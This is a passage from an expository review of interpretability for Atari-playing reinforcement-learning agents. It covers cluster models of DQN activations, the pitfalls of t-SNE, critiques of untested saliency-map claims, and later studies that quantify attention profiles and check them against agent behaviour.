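(The published solution has a plus sign where this equation needs a minus, presumably a misprint.)

The result depends on the number of clusters and the size of the window. Baram and colleagues tried every combination of 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7, which makes 77, and ranked the models by four criteria:

- The value error is the difference between the model's cluster values and the DQN's average estimates for the same clusters, relative to the size of those estimates.
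- Inertia is the total squared distance between the states and the centres of their clusters, so compact clusters have low inertia.
- The intensity factor compares moves within clusters with moves between them, and favours models in which the agent stays in a cluster for a long time.
- Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next cluster. It is zero if each cluster always leads to the same one.

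They went down the four rankings together and chose the first combination that had appeared in all of them. The criteria conflict to some extent, because a wide window lengthens the agent's stay in each cluster but makes the clusters less compact.

For Breakout, the automatic clusters largely agreed with the hand-drawn ones and included the digging of the left tunnel. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), an early workshop version with 20 clusters, averaged the screens in each cluster. One cluster with a single main exit had a clear average image of the agent digging the tunnel. Clusters with several exits had more confusing images and less definite skills.

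### How well the model fits

The best evidence for the model is that Zahavy and colleagues found its value for each cluster to be very similar to the DQN's. The model's values depend on the rewards and moves in the recorded games, while the DQN's are the network's own estimates. The match therefore suggests that the network's estimates are about right on average, and that some twenty clusters are enough to preserve the main differences in value.

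However, the match isn't independent evidence for the clusters, because the DQN's value estimate is one of the three numbers that define them, and a small value error is one of the four criteria for choosing the model. A good match could occur even if the network did not organise its play into these clusters.

Baram and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of those scored better on any of the four criteria. This test is easy to pass because random clusters scatter consecutive moments of play, so almost any grouping of similar moments would beat them. Consecutive inputs to a DQN share three of their four frames, so even an untrained network would respond to them similarly. A harder test would use clusters of raw screens or of an untrained network's activations.

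In most clusters, the agent scored higher in games where it more often made the move that the model rated best. Baram and colleagues also ran an experiment they called the eject button. They used the model to compare new games with earlier high-scoring and low-scoring ones, and stopped a game once its moves looked more like the low-scoring ones. The games they didn't stop averaged 400 in Breakout, against 293 for all games. The averages were 6,780 against 5,641 in Seaquest, and 241 against 230 in Pacman.

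The gain in this experiment came from leaving out games that were going badly, not from better play by the agent. But the model did predict something about games that were not used to build it, which the value match cannot show.

Baram and colleagues went further and claimed that DQNs learn "an underlying spatio-temporal model of the problem". Their results support the more modest claim that a small model can summarise how the agent plays. They acknowledged that the skills depend on the clustering and inherit its flaws, and that the model reveals little about how the agent acts within a skill.

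A recent study using a descendant of the method also summarises behaviour, but shows even less about what is inside the network. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied a simulated running robot controlled by a network trained with TD3, an actor-critic method. They clustered 17 measurements of the robot's posture and motion, not the network's activations. They tried 2 to 20 clusters and chose 10, the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict. They found repeating phases of the robot's gait and concluded that the policy had acquired them internally, but a running body goes through regular phases whatever is controlling it.

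### Where judgement enters

The machine-learning conference ICML accepted Zahavy and colleagues' paper in 2016, and its reviewers noted that the plots take effort to interpret. One complained that the paper didn't explain the colours, and had to assume that red stood for high values and blue for low ones. Another wrote that the method "remains largely a manual process", with related states spread over several clusters whose boundaries weren't always obvious. The same reviewer found the results convincing and thought the plots could save time compared with watching replays.

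Even with a legend to explain the colours, someone has to decide which features to colour by. A researcher who colours the Seaquest plot by oxygen can see that the network separates high from low oxygen. If the network separated states by something that nobody had thought to program, the researcher might attribute the separation to whichever available feature happened to vary with it.

The states in a cluster may share a clear feature without it being clear why the network values them as it does. One Pacman cluster contains the states in which a valuable bonus box is on the screen, and the network gives them low values. In the draft sent to reviewers, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that the agent had not yet learned the right values. A reviewer pointed out that the usual limit on rewards in DQN training would make the size of the bonus almost irrelevant, and a later version gives this as the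 reason. The new explanation came from knowing how DQNs are trained, which the plot can't show.

The number of clusters is also a matter of judgement. Zahavy and colleagues chose 15 to 25 because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. That is sensible for a summary that people have to read, but the resulting number of skills is not a finding about the network.

t-SNE plots can also misrepresent the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested the method on data whose structure they already knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the plot, because t-SNE adjusts to local density. Three clusters often looked equally spaced even when one pair was five times as far apart as another. Random noise formed convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2, though not at 30,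 the setting that Zahavy and colleagues used.

A perplexity of 30 causes a different problem in large data sets. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that if the points start in random positions, the final arrangement of the clusters is almost arbitrary. In data from 23,822 mouse brain cells, related cell types ended up on separate islands with unrelated types between them. For large data sets they recommend combining the usual perplexity with one equal to 1% of the number of points, which for 120,000 game states would be 1,200. On the Seaquest plot, several separate patches carry the same cluster number. The network may distinguish between these patches, or t-SNE may have separated them.

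t-SNE can also make weak clusters look strong. Bergam and colleagues proved that adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. In the formula for the neighbour scores, this multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between states in the same cluster and 4 between states in different clusters, so that different clusters are twice as far apart. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, and states in different clusters are now only about 1.5% farther apart than states in the same one. Both data sets give exactly the same plot.

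The plots still have some value despite these results. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that clusters do appear on the plot if they are well separated in the data. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and the evidence on both methods (UMAP is a newer alternative to t-SNE). They concluded that both are suitable for finding clusters and neighbours but not for comparing distances or densities, which people often use them for.

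By this standard, the readings of the three games are fairly safe, because they rely mostly on which states belong together and in what order they occur. The semi-aggregated model is less safe, because K-means uses distances on the plot. Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but kept t-SNE because it was fast and gave "nice results".

Researchers still draw more ambitious conclusions from such plots. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares UMAP plots of a DQN and a transformer-based agent that explored better. It describes the DQN's points as "diffuse and entangled" and interprets this as a sign of weak semantic structure. But such plots represent the compactness and separation of groups poorly. Repeating the projection would be a useful check, since *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*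 (2026) reports that clusters in some data sets change from run to run, and that hiding this variation encourages confirmation bias. A stable plot wouldn't prove that the clusters are real, though, because some projections of noise are very stable.

Even a better projection would show only the states it was given. The DQN in Seaquest never visited the bottom third of the screen, so its plot can't show how the network would respond to a diver there. The Breakout agent carved its tunnel on the left, and its plot can't show whether the network would treat a ready-made tunnel on the right the same way. Mnih and colleagues also added states from 30 minutes of a human playing Space Invaders. These formed a similar structure, which the researchers took as evidence that the network's representation generalises to other ways of playing, but they were still ordinary positions in an unaltered game.

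An experimenter could also record the activations for an edited board, but measuring their distances in the hidden layer directly is better than looking for them on an existing plot, because standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new points. Kobak and Berens put each new point at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours, and they warn that this assumes the plot already contains points of the same kind. With this method, a board unlike any the agent had seen would still be placed among the familiar ones.

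## The objection that these explanations are subjective and hard to falsify

A person has to interpret a saliency map or cluster plot before it explains anything, and Atrey and colleagues argue that researchers rarely check their interpretations. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, deals only with saliency maps. It surveys the claims researchers had made, gives a causal argument for why such claims are hard to support, and reports experiments on Breakout and Amidar.

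### What the survey found

The survey started from 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient maps, blurring, object maps or attention maps. In 11 of them, researchers used saliency maps to support 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. In every claim, they took the bright areas to be what the agent is focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation, for example that the agent has learned a certain strategy. Only three claims come with further experimental evidence, and none of the 21 claims about gradient maps or the nine about attention maps do.

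More than half of the 46 claims come from two papers, so the sample is less varied than it appears from these totals. The appendix by Atrey and colleagues lists 17 claims from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) by Yang, Bai and colleagues, whose agent is a descendant of the DQN, and another eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Sorting the claims also took some judgement. The main text presents Zahavy and colleagues' claim about score digits as an explanation, while the appendix marks it as not offering one. But moving a few claims between categories would still leave nearly all of them untested.

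The three claims with further evidence make the record look worse, because the ideas behind them don't seem to have come from saliency maps. Two are from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). Annasamy and Sycara built a variant of the DQN that compares each game state with 20 learned reference points per action, each standing for a fixed Q-value. They then turned the reference points back into images. The images for Ms. Pacman showed yellow blobs in various places, which suggested that the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man.

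To test this, Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right next to a route the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and kept to its usual route. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which succeeded against a triangular formation of ships. When Annasamy and Sycara inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

The images were poor explanations. Actions chosen by comparing the screen with the images matched the agent's choice at most 31% of the time in Ms. Pacman, compared with about 11% for random choices. The images still led to an idea that passed a test, although the test used a few positions that Annasamy and Sycara had designed to expose the fault.

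The third claim is from Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018), who generated Seaquest screens to give a chosen action a high Q-value. Many of these screens showed the oxygen almost gone, whichever action they had chosen. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They then watched it play several games and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

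### Claims that someone could test, and claims that nobody could

Many of the other 43 claims are testable, but nobody had tested them. One paper on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, describes the agent as correctly ignoring a line of distant cars and focusing on more dangerous ones nearby. An experimenter could remove the distant cars and see whether the agent acts differently. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) describes "tripwires" that an agent places on the screen. In Space Invaders, there is supposedly one on each side of the ship, and the agent dodges when a bullet crosses either one. An experimenter could check this by placing bullets just inside and just outside a tripwire.

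Other claims have no obvious test. In Enduro, the player must overtake a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues noticed that when 13 cars remained, the bright area moved from the cars to the display that counts them down, and they wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues call this fault unfalsifiability. Their example is the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because they see no way to show that a misunderstanding did not occur. The problem is the wording more than the idea. If "misunderstood" means that the network values shooting at a diver as highly as shooting at an enemy in the same place, an experimenter could test the claim by swapping one for the other and comparing the Q-values.

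Critics object that explanations based on saliency maps are subjective. A saliency method has no definition of "aiming", so it can't measure whether an agent aims more in one game than in another. If two people interpret the same map differently, they can't use it to determine who is right.

The last fault is cognitive bias. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into kinds of object and working out how these affect each other. Atrey and colleagues suspect that researchers expect the network to do the same. Researchers take a bright patch on the ball as a sign that the network has a concept of a ball, and a bright ball, paddle and tunnel as a sign that it is aiming at the tunnel.

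Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, make the same complaint about neural network research in general. They compare looking through visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of an inkblot reveal their own preoccupations. A vivid picture gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, so they recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture seems. They also warn about selection. An Atari agent produces thousands of frames, and a researcher who needs three for a paper may unintentionally choose ones that fit their explanation.

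### Where a saliency method intervenes

The argument about causes concerns what happens when a saliency method changes the screen. Let *g* be the game state, *F* the part of the game that draws the screen, and *N* the network, so that the network's output in ordinary play is *N(F(g))*. Methods that blur or mask make some change *m* after the game has drawn the screen, and compare these two outputs:

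$$N\big(F(g)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad N\big(m(F(g))\big)$$

An experimenter who edits the game changes *g* to *g′* and lets the game draw the result:

$$N\big(F(g)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad N\big(F(g')\big)$$

In ordinary play, the game state alone determines the pixels. Blurring also changes them, so the result may be an image the game can't produce, such as a smudged ball in Breakout. The network saw no such images in training, so it never learned to give sensible outputs for them. If the output changes a lot, it may be because the network needed the ball's position, or just because the image is strange.

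Decker, Tresp and Buettner, in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for inputs that an explanation method has altered. A DQN outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence that its outputs for such inputs are unreliable too.

Painting an object out completely can cause the opposite problem. Breakout shows no ball after the player loses one and before the next is launched. If a program paints over the ball in all four frames, the network may respond as it would to a lost ball. The map would then show how much having a ball in play matters, rather than how much the network uses the ball's position.

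The diagram also includes the person interpreting the map, who sees bright pixels and a behaviour and infers something inside the network that could have produced both. There are usually several possibilities. A viewer may see a missing patch of bricks as a tunnel, but the same pixels also mark where the agent usually hits the ball and show that it has already scored a certain number of points.

The three kinds of intervention that Atrey and colleagues distinguish differ in what they change besides the pixels:

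| Intervention | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | unchanged | unchanged | adding noise that a person wouldn't notice but that changes the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | unchanged | mirroring the Breakout board from left to right |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed unintentionally | teleporting the player to a new position |

Because most saliency methods produce distortions, Atrey and colleagues recommend testing claims about strategy with semantics-preserving interventions.

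Whether an edit is a fair test depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring the board preserves the concept of a tunnel but not the concept of a tunnel on the left, so it is a fair test of whether the agent aims at tunnels in general. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the left would fail this test, even though the narrower claim that it aims at left-side tunnels would be true. Experimenters therefore have to decide which concept a claim is about before they edit anything.

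### A template for testable claims

To make claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues suggest stating them in a fixed form:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned}\ \{R\},\ \text{resulting in}\ \{B\}$$

*X* is a set of concepts a person can identify on the screen, *R* is a representation inside the network, and *B* is a behaviour. In the Breakout example, the bricks are salient and the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

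The template makes one of the survey's looser claims easier to test. Yang and colleagues wrote that the Enduro agent recognises dawn from the light grey sky and orange mountains, and "gets ready early" for the next day's race. Restated in the template, the claim is that the sky and mountains are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise dawn by their colours, which results in its accelerating before the race starts. This version replaces "getting ready" with acceleration, which can be measured. An experimenter could show the dawn colours earlier in the night, or keep the night colours until morning, without changing anything else. If the agent accelerates at the usual time regardless of the colours, the claim is false.

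The arrow in the template marks a step that needs testing, though it looks like a logical implication. If the sky raises all the Q-values equally, it could be salient without affecting when the agent accelerates. The agent could also have learned to recognise dawn without using this to decide when to start.

The template has no place for a rival explanation, which Leavitt and Morcos think a strong hypothesis should include. They show this by improving a hypothesis in stages. The first version is that neurons which respond to one feature are the "foundation" of how a network functions, and no result could count against that. A better version predicts that switching those neurons off will make the network less accurate. The best version adds a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and specifies which results would favour each. For Enduro, a rival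 might be that the agent responds to the display of remaining cars, which an experimenter could alter separately from the sky.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". A researcher can use a map to find an idea worth testing, but needs other evidence before calling the idea an explanation. Getting that evidence doesn't always require editing the game. For example, a researcher who believes that objects become more salient as they get closer can check recorded games to see whether salience and distance are correlated. If they aren't, one is unlikely to cause the other.

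Their tests used A2C agents with the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN, and the saliency often failed to behave as the claims predicted. They warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, which may carry over information from before the change. Ordinary DQNs have no memory of this kind, so they suit this kind of test.

### How much of this applies to saliency itself

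The objection about impossible screens applies fully only to methods that blur or mask the screen. A gradient map starts from a real screen, though it describes the effect of small changes that the game might never make. Relevance propagation and attention maps don't change the screen at all, so this objection alone doesn't apply to the nine attention claims in the survey, including the tripwires.

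Inferring an agent's concepts or strategy from a saliency map is a problem for every kind of map. Even a perfectly accurate map assigns numbers to pixels, and the same numbers are compatible with different concepts and strategies.

The researchers who use the maps, however, are responsible for the lack of experiments. The survey may also exaggerate this lack, because it records only whether an experiment accompanied each claim, not whether there was other evidence. For example, it does not count Zahavy and colleagues' observation that their Seaquest agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available, although this supports part of what they wrote about divers. The survey also does not show how carefully researchers used saliency maps in the other 79 papers, because it counts only papers that made claims about behaviour.

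Researchers have not changed how they use saliency maps much since then. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps, and most of the experiments used Atari games. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. The paper found only two earlier studies that analysed maps systematically and quantitatively.

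Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody can verify an explanation of a deep network, because nobody knows independently how the network works. They cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor, the MOS 6502. Even with perfect data, the methods produced structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised.

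The Atari 2600 contains a cheaper version of the same chip, so Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in software as a test case for explanation methods. Their software matches the reference emulator exactly in memory and on screen for all 64 supported games. It also provides approximate gradients, so a researcher can trace a pixel back to the bytes that produced it and compare the result with the known mechanism.

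This gives complete knowledge of how the game state becomes pixels, but not of how a DQN turns pixels into Q-values. A method could work on the console and still fail on a network. Maier and colleagues are right that a successful experiment can't prove an explanation correct. But an experiment can refute a wrong explanation even when the full mechanism is unknown, and few of the claims in the survey had been tested even in this way.

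### Whether it extends to cluster plots

Atrey and colleagues did not survey cluster plots. Their objection about impossible screens doesn't apply to these plots, because every point comes from a screen that the game drew.

The objection about backwards reasoning does apply. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out that Atari games have fixed scenery, so states with the same meaning usually look alike. When such states share a cluster, one can't tell whether the network is responding to their meaning or their appearance. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Procgen, whose games generate new levels, and trained PPO agents (an actor-critic method) with an extra module that sorts states into clusters during training. The clusters grouped similar situations from levels that looked different. Fifteen people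 watched clips from each cluster and mostly agreed with statements about how interpretable the clusters were.

This is better evidence of meaning than an Atari plot can give, but the extra module influences the agent's activations. An ordinary PPO agent's activations formed no clear clusters under t-SNE, so training with the module may have created part of the structure. The ratings also have the weakness that Leavitt and Morcos describe, since people can find a group of clips easy to interpret even if the network groups them by some other feature.

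Bias may be an even greater problem for cluster plots than for saliency maps. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) notes that people are prone to a "clustering illusion", seeing groups in random data, and that they prefer eye-catching plots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found papers that marked clusters by drawing rectangles or ellipses around them. This goes against visualisation researchers' guidelines and makes the clusters less credible. It also found researchers using methods poorly suited to finding clusters. These findings are not specific to game-playing agents, but Zahavy and colleagues also drew their clusters by hand.

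t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments in which it failed to show the groups in well-clustered data, so a plot without clusters is weak evidence that the network has none. They also cite a theoretical result that any method for plotting data in a few dimensions must misrepresent neighbours for almost all possible inputs. A trained network's activations may be more orderly than most inputs, but that has to be checked in the original 512 dimensions.

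Claims about clusters have in one respect been tested more than claims about saliency, because Zahavy and colleagues compared their cluster model with random models and with new games. These tests measure how well the model summarises play, but they don't show whether "carving a tunnel" correctly describes a cluster.

In one case, Zahavy and colleagues used their cluster plots in an exploratory way. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so a DQN uses blank ones. On the plots, these opening states formed their own clusters, with wrong value estimates. They suggested repeating the first frame instead and testing whether that helps.

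Their interpretation of the Seaquest plot fits the template too. Because states separate by oxygen level, they infer that the agent has learned to represent how much oxygen is left, and that this makes it surface before the oxygen runs out. An experimenter could pause the game with a diver aboard, lower the oxygen and change nothing else. If the hidden activations moved towards those of other low-oxygen states, that would show only that the network responds to the oxygen bar. To support the full claim, the experiment would also have to show that the submarine surfaces earlier than it does when the oxygen is left alone.

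## The view that saliency is useful once measured and checked against behaviour

Some researchers accept much of this criticism but still think saliency maps can support an explanation if researchers quantify them and check the results against the agent's behaviour. The fullest example is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Charlotte Beylier and four colleagues in Leipzig, which first appeared in November 2025 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They measure how much saliency each object in a game receives, compare groups of agents under the same conditions, and test whether differences in saliency go with differences in behaviour. They also track the measurements through training and repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods.

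### From a map to a profile

The measurement starts with a list of objects, which for Breakout are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. A program locates the moving objects from the game's memory and the fixed ones from their known positions, then assigns each pixel to one of these objects or to the background.

Beylier and colleagues then apply relevance propagation in two stages. They first divide the output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keep the smallest set of units that accounts for 90% of it. They then trace each of these units down to the pixels separately and add up the pixels of each object:

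$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_{o}(x)$$

*X* is the set of inputs, *S* is the set of units kept, *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*, and *R*ₒ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the fraction of that unit's relevance that falls on object *o*. Suppose two units have relevances of 3 and 1, and the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a tenth of the second's. The ball then scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6. The scores of all the objects form the agent's attention profile.

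Every agent gets the same 50 inputs, taken from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents, so the profiles of DQNs depend on screens from another kind of agent's play. When the researchers instead collected fresh inputs for each measurement, the final Breakout profiles were similar, though the amounts for DQN and QR-DQN differed partway through training.

This measure gives large objects an advantage because, unlike the one Lapuschkin and colleagues used for DQNs, it doesn't divide by the object's size. In a test with A2C agents on a custom version of Pong, doubling the ball's size raised its share even before training began. A profile in which the bricks have a larger share than the ball is therefore weak evidence that the bricks matter more. Comparing two agents' shares for the same bricks on the same screens is much safer.

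### Recolouring the bricks

The Atari study covered Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. For each game, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, and the value-based DQN and QR-DQN. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and 512-unit hidden layer.

In Breakout, saliency at first changed in much the same way for all four kinds of agent. Before the agents played noticeably better, the shares of saliency on the bricks and the score display fell, and those on the ball and the paddle rose. Saliency then shifted back towards the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but not for the A2C and PPO agents.

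To see whether this difference mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play on. As a control, they changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. They measured the effect as a proportion of the usual reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

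Each *r* is an average over ten games. An agent whose average falls from 400 to 40 after the change has a Δ*r* of −0.9. They repeated the test on all ten agents of each kind after every million training steps.

| Agent | Bricks' share of attention | Usual score | Recoloured bricks | Recoloured score display and wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | Δ*r* fell towards −1 | no measurable effect |
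| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | Δ*r* fell towards −1 | no measurable effect |
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | Δ*r* near 0 | no measurable effect |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | Δ*r* near 0 | no measurable effect |

The QR-DQN result is the most informative. These agents scored as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game, so their scores gave no reason to expect their collapse, but their attention profile did. This is the kind of test the critics had asked for, because the expectation would have been wrong if the A2C agents had also collapsed or the QR-DQN agents had not.

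The profiles also differed between algorithms in the other three games. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of the 40 profiles in a game, ranked the 780 distances, and compared the ranks within and between algorithms using a standard statistic:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

Here *n* is 40, and the two averages are the mean ranks of distances between agents with different algorithms and between agents with the same one. *R* is 0 if the algorithm makes no difference, and 1 if any two agents with the same algorithm are more alike than any two with different ones. *R* was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The *p*-value was 0.01 in all four games, the lowest possible when comparing the real grouping with 99 random ones.

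These figures show that agents trained in the same way end up with similar profiles, but not that the profiles are accurate, since a faulty method could be just as consistent. The behavioural test is better evidence of accuracy, but it covers only Breakout.

That test also has a weakness, because a change of colour may disrupt perception in general. Preprocessing reduces the new brick colours to different shades of grey. A DQN's early filters respond to such contrasts, so the agent may fail because it can no longer detect the ball near the wall, not because it was using the bricks to decide where to aim. The control does not rule this out, because the ball never crosses the score display. A2C and PPO agents coped with the same change, so the change doesn't disrupt every network of this design, but their filters may have been less sensitive to brightness. Removing some bricks while leaving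 the rest in their usual colours would better test whether an agent uses their arrangement.

### The replay buffer

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer causes the value-based agents' preference for bricks. Training repeatedly on stored experiences may amplify rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks. A2C and PPO have no buffer, so they would not be affected. The researchers trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million entries, with three agents for each setting.

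The bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% with the small buffers to about 60% with the large ones. DQNs with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, even when their normal scores were similar. This strengthens the evidence linking the profile to behaviour, because the researchers changed one setting within the same algorithm, and both saliency and fragility changed with it. QR-DQN showed the effect less clearly, and the researchers concede that something else may contribute to its sensitivity. The experiment is also small, with three agents per setting.

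Earlier results on DQNs support the same conclusion. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained DQNs on Breakout with replay memories that held 50,000, one million or five million game states, and measured the relevance of the tunnel. With the largest memory, the tunnel's relevance rose later and more abruptly than with the smallest, and ended higher. The researchers suggest that a large memory stays full of poorly played early games for a long time, while a small one can't hold enough late-game positions for the network to learn the tunnel strategy well.

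They also found that DQNs with two convolutional layers instead of three took about five epochs longer to focus on the ball and the paddle, but eventually put more relevance on the tunnel. Beylier and colleagues used one network design throughout, so design can't account for the differences between their four algorithms.

Like relevance, the gap between Q-values became more focused during training. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value on each frame, as a fraction of the highest. After two epochs, it fluctuated without any clear pattern. After 200, it was close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. These gaps come straight from the network's outputs, so they confirm without any saliency map that the DQN had learned when its choice of action matters.

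### Does the score display matter?

The control condition seems to contradict the older claim by Zahavy and colleagues that DQNs base their value estimates partly on the score digits.

Zahavy and colleagues looked at the gradient of the value estimate, while Beylier and colleagues measured the reward that agents earned. Digits that shift all the Q-values equally would show up in the gradient but not in the reward.

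The control was also not designed to test the older claim. Recolouring changes how the digits look but not the number they show. Zahavy and colleagues were worried about the second wall of bricks, which the agents in the newer study would rarely have reached, since their average scores were about 400 at most. A direct test would change the number in the game's memory, leave the bricks unchanged, and record both the Q-values and the chosen action.

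The older maps may also assign saliency to the wrong object. Beylier and colleagues repeated their measurements on custom Pong using gradient maps, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring. All three attributed more attention to the agent's score display than relevance propagation did. They suggest that these maps are less sharp, so some of the paddle's saliency may spill onto the digits when the paddle is near the top of the screen. These were A2C agents, but gradient maps of DQNs could have the same fault.

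The four methods agreed more on differences between groups of agents than on absolute amounts. On custom Pong, the three alternatives each put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the main profiles leave out. Beylier and colleagues take this as support for choosing relevance propagation. But sparser maps aren't necessarily more accurate, and a network may use some of the background.

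### Two balls in Pong

In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues changed the rewards while keeping the screen almost the same. They wrote their own version of Pong and trained A2C agents on three variants. The baseline had one ball. The distractor variant added a second ball that was worth no points. In the dual variant, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. A workshop paper, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, had already combined three Pong variants with a behavioural test.

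Agents in the distractor variant attended most to the ordinary ball, and those in the dual variant to the second one. The two groups of 50 agents separated almost perfectly (*R* = 0.97). The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. When the researchers trained new agents with the balls' colours swapped, the preferences stayed the same, so brightness doesn't explain them.

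Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted most of this without a saliency map. The more useful result is that agents in the distractor variant gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went after it, which one would not expect from the rewards alone. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger effect of rewards on attention in agents trained to drive. In several scenarios, the correlation between attention and risk had opposite signs for agents trained with a complete reward function and those trained with a minimal one.

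The last experiment by Beylier and colleagues is less convincing. They trained PPO agents to press buttons with a simulated, muscle-driven arm. Agents trained with moving buttons gave them more attention than agents trained with fixed buttons did (*p* = 0.009), which suggests that the agents with fixed buttons had learned where to reach without looking. However, the agents with moving buttons performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is partly between agents that had learned the task and agents that had not. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

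### Comparison with human gaze

An attention profile, like an object map, covers only the objects someone has chosen. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can bias the result, and that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label. Guo, Zhang and colleagues avoided labels by comparing saliency maps with where expert players look (*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2020).

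Their agents used PPO and played six Atari games. The gaze data came from people who played almost frame by frame, with time to look at whatever they needed. Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict human gaze on new screens, because agents often reach positions that experts avoid. They made the agents' maps by blurring parts of the screen and compared the two kinds of map in two ways. One was an ordinary correlation. The other was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is:

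$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} Q(i,j)\,\log\frac{Q(i,j)}{P(i,j)}$$

*P* is the agent's map and *Q* the human one, each scaled to sum to one. The divergence is large when people look where the agent's map is dark. It penalises the opposite case much less, which is sensible because people can keep track of things without looking at them.

The average correlation with human gaze rose from 0.17 for untrained agents to 0.32 for trained ones. The gaze predictor itself reached only 0.56 on real gaze. During training, similarity to human gaze correlated with the agent's score at 0.81 on average. Much of this correlation may arise because both increase as training goes on, although similarity to a map of moving objects correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.40.

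The weight on future rewards, γ, also changed the maps. In Breakout, agents with a γ of 0.9 focused mainly on the ball, those with 0.9999 on the number of lives left, and those with 0.99 on both. In Seaquest, the maps highlighted an approaching enemy for agents with a γ of 0.9 and the oxygen bar for agents with the usual 0.99. The agents with a γ of 0.9 scored 15% higher. A bright oxygen bar may therefore reflect how far ahead the agent's value estimates reach rather than what it is about to do.

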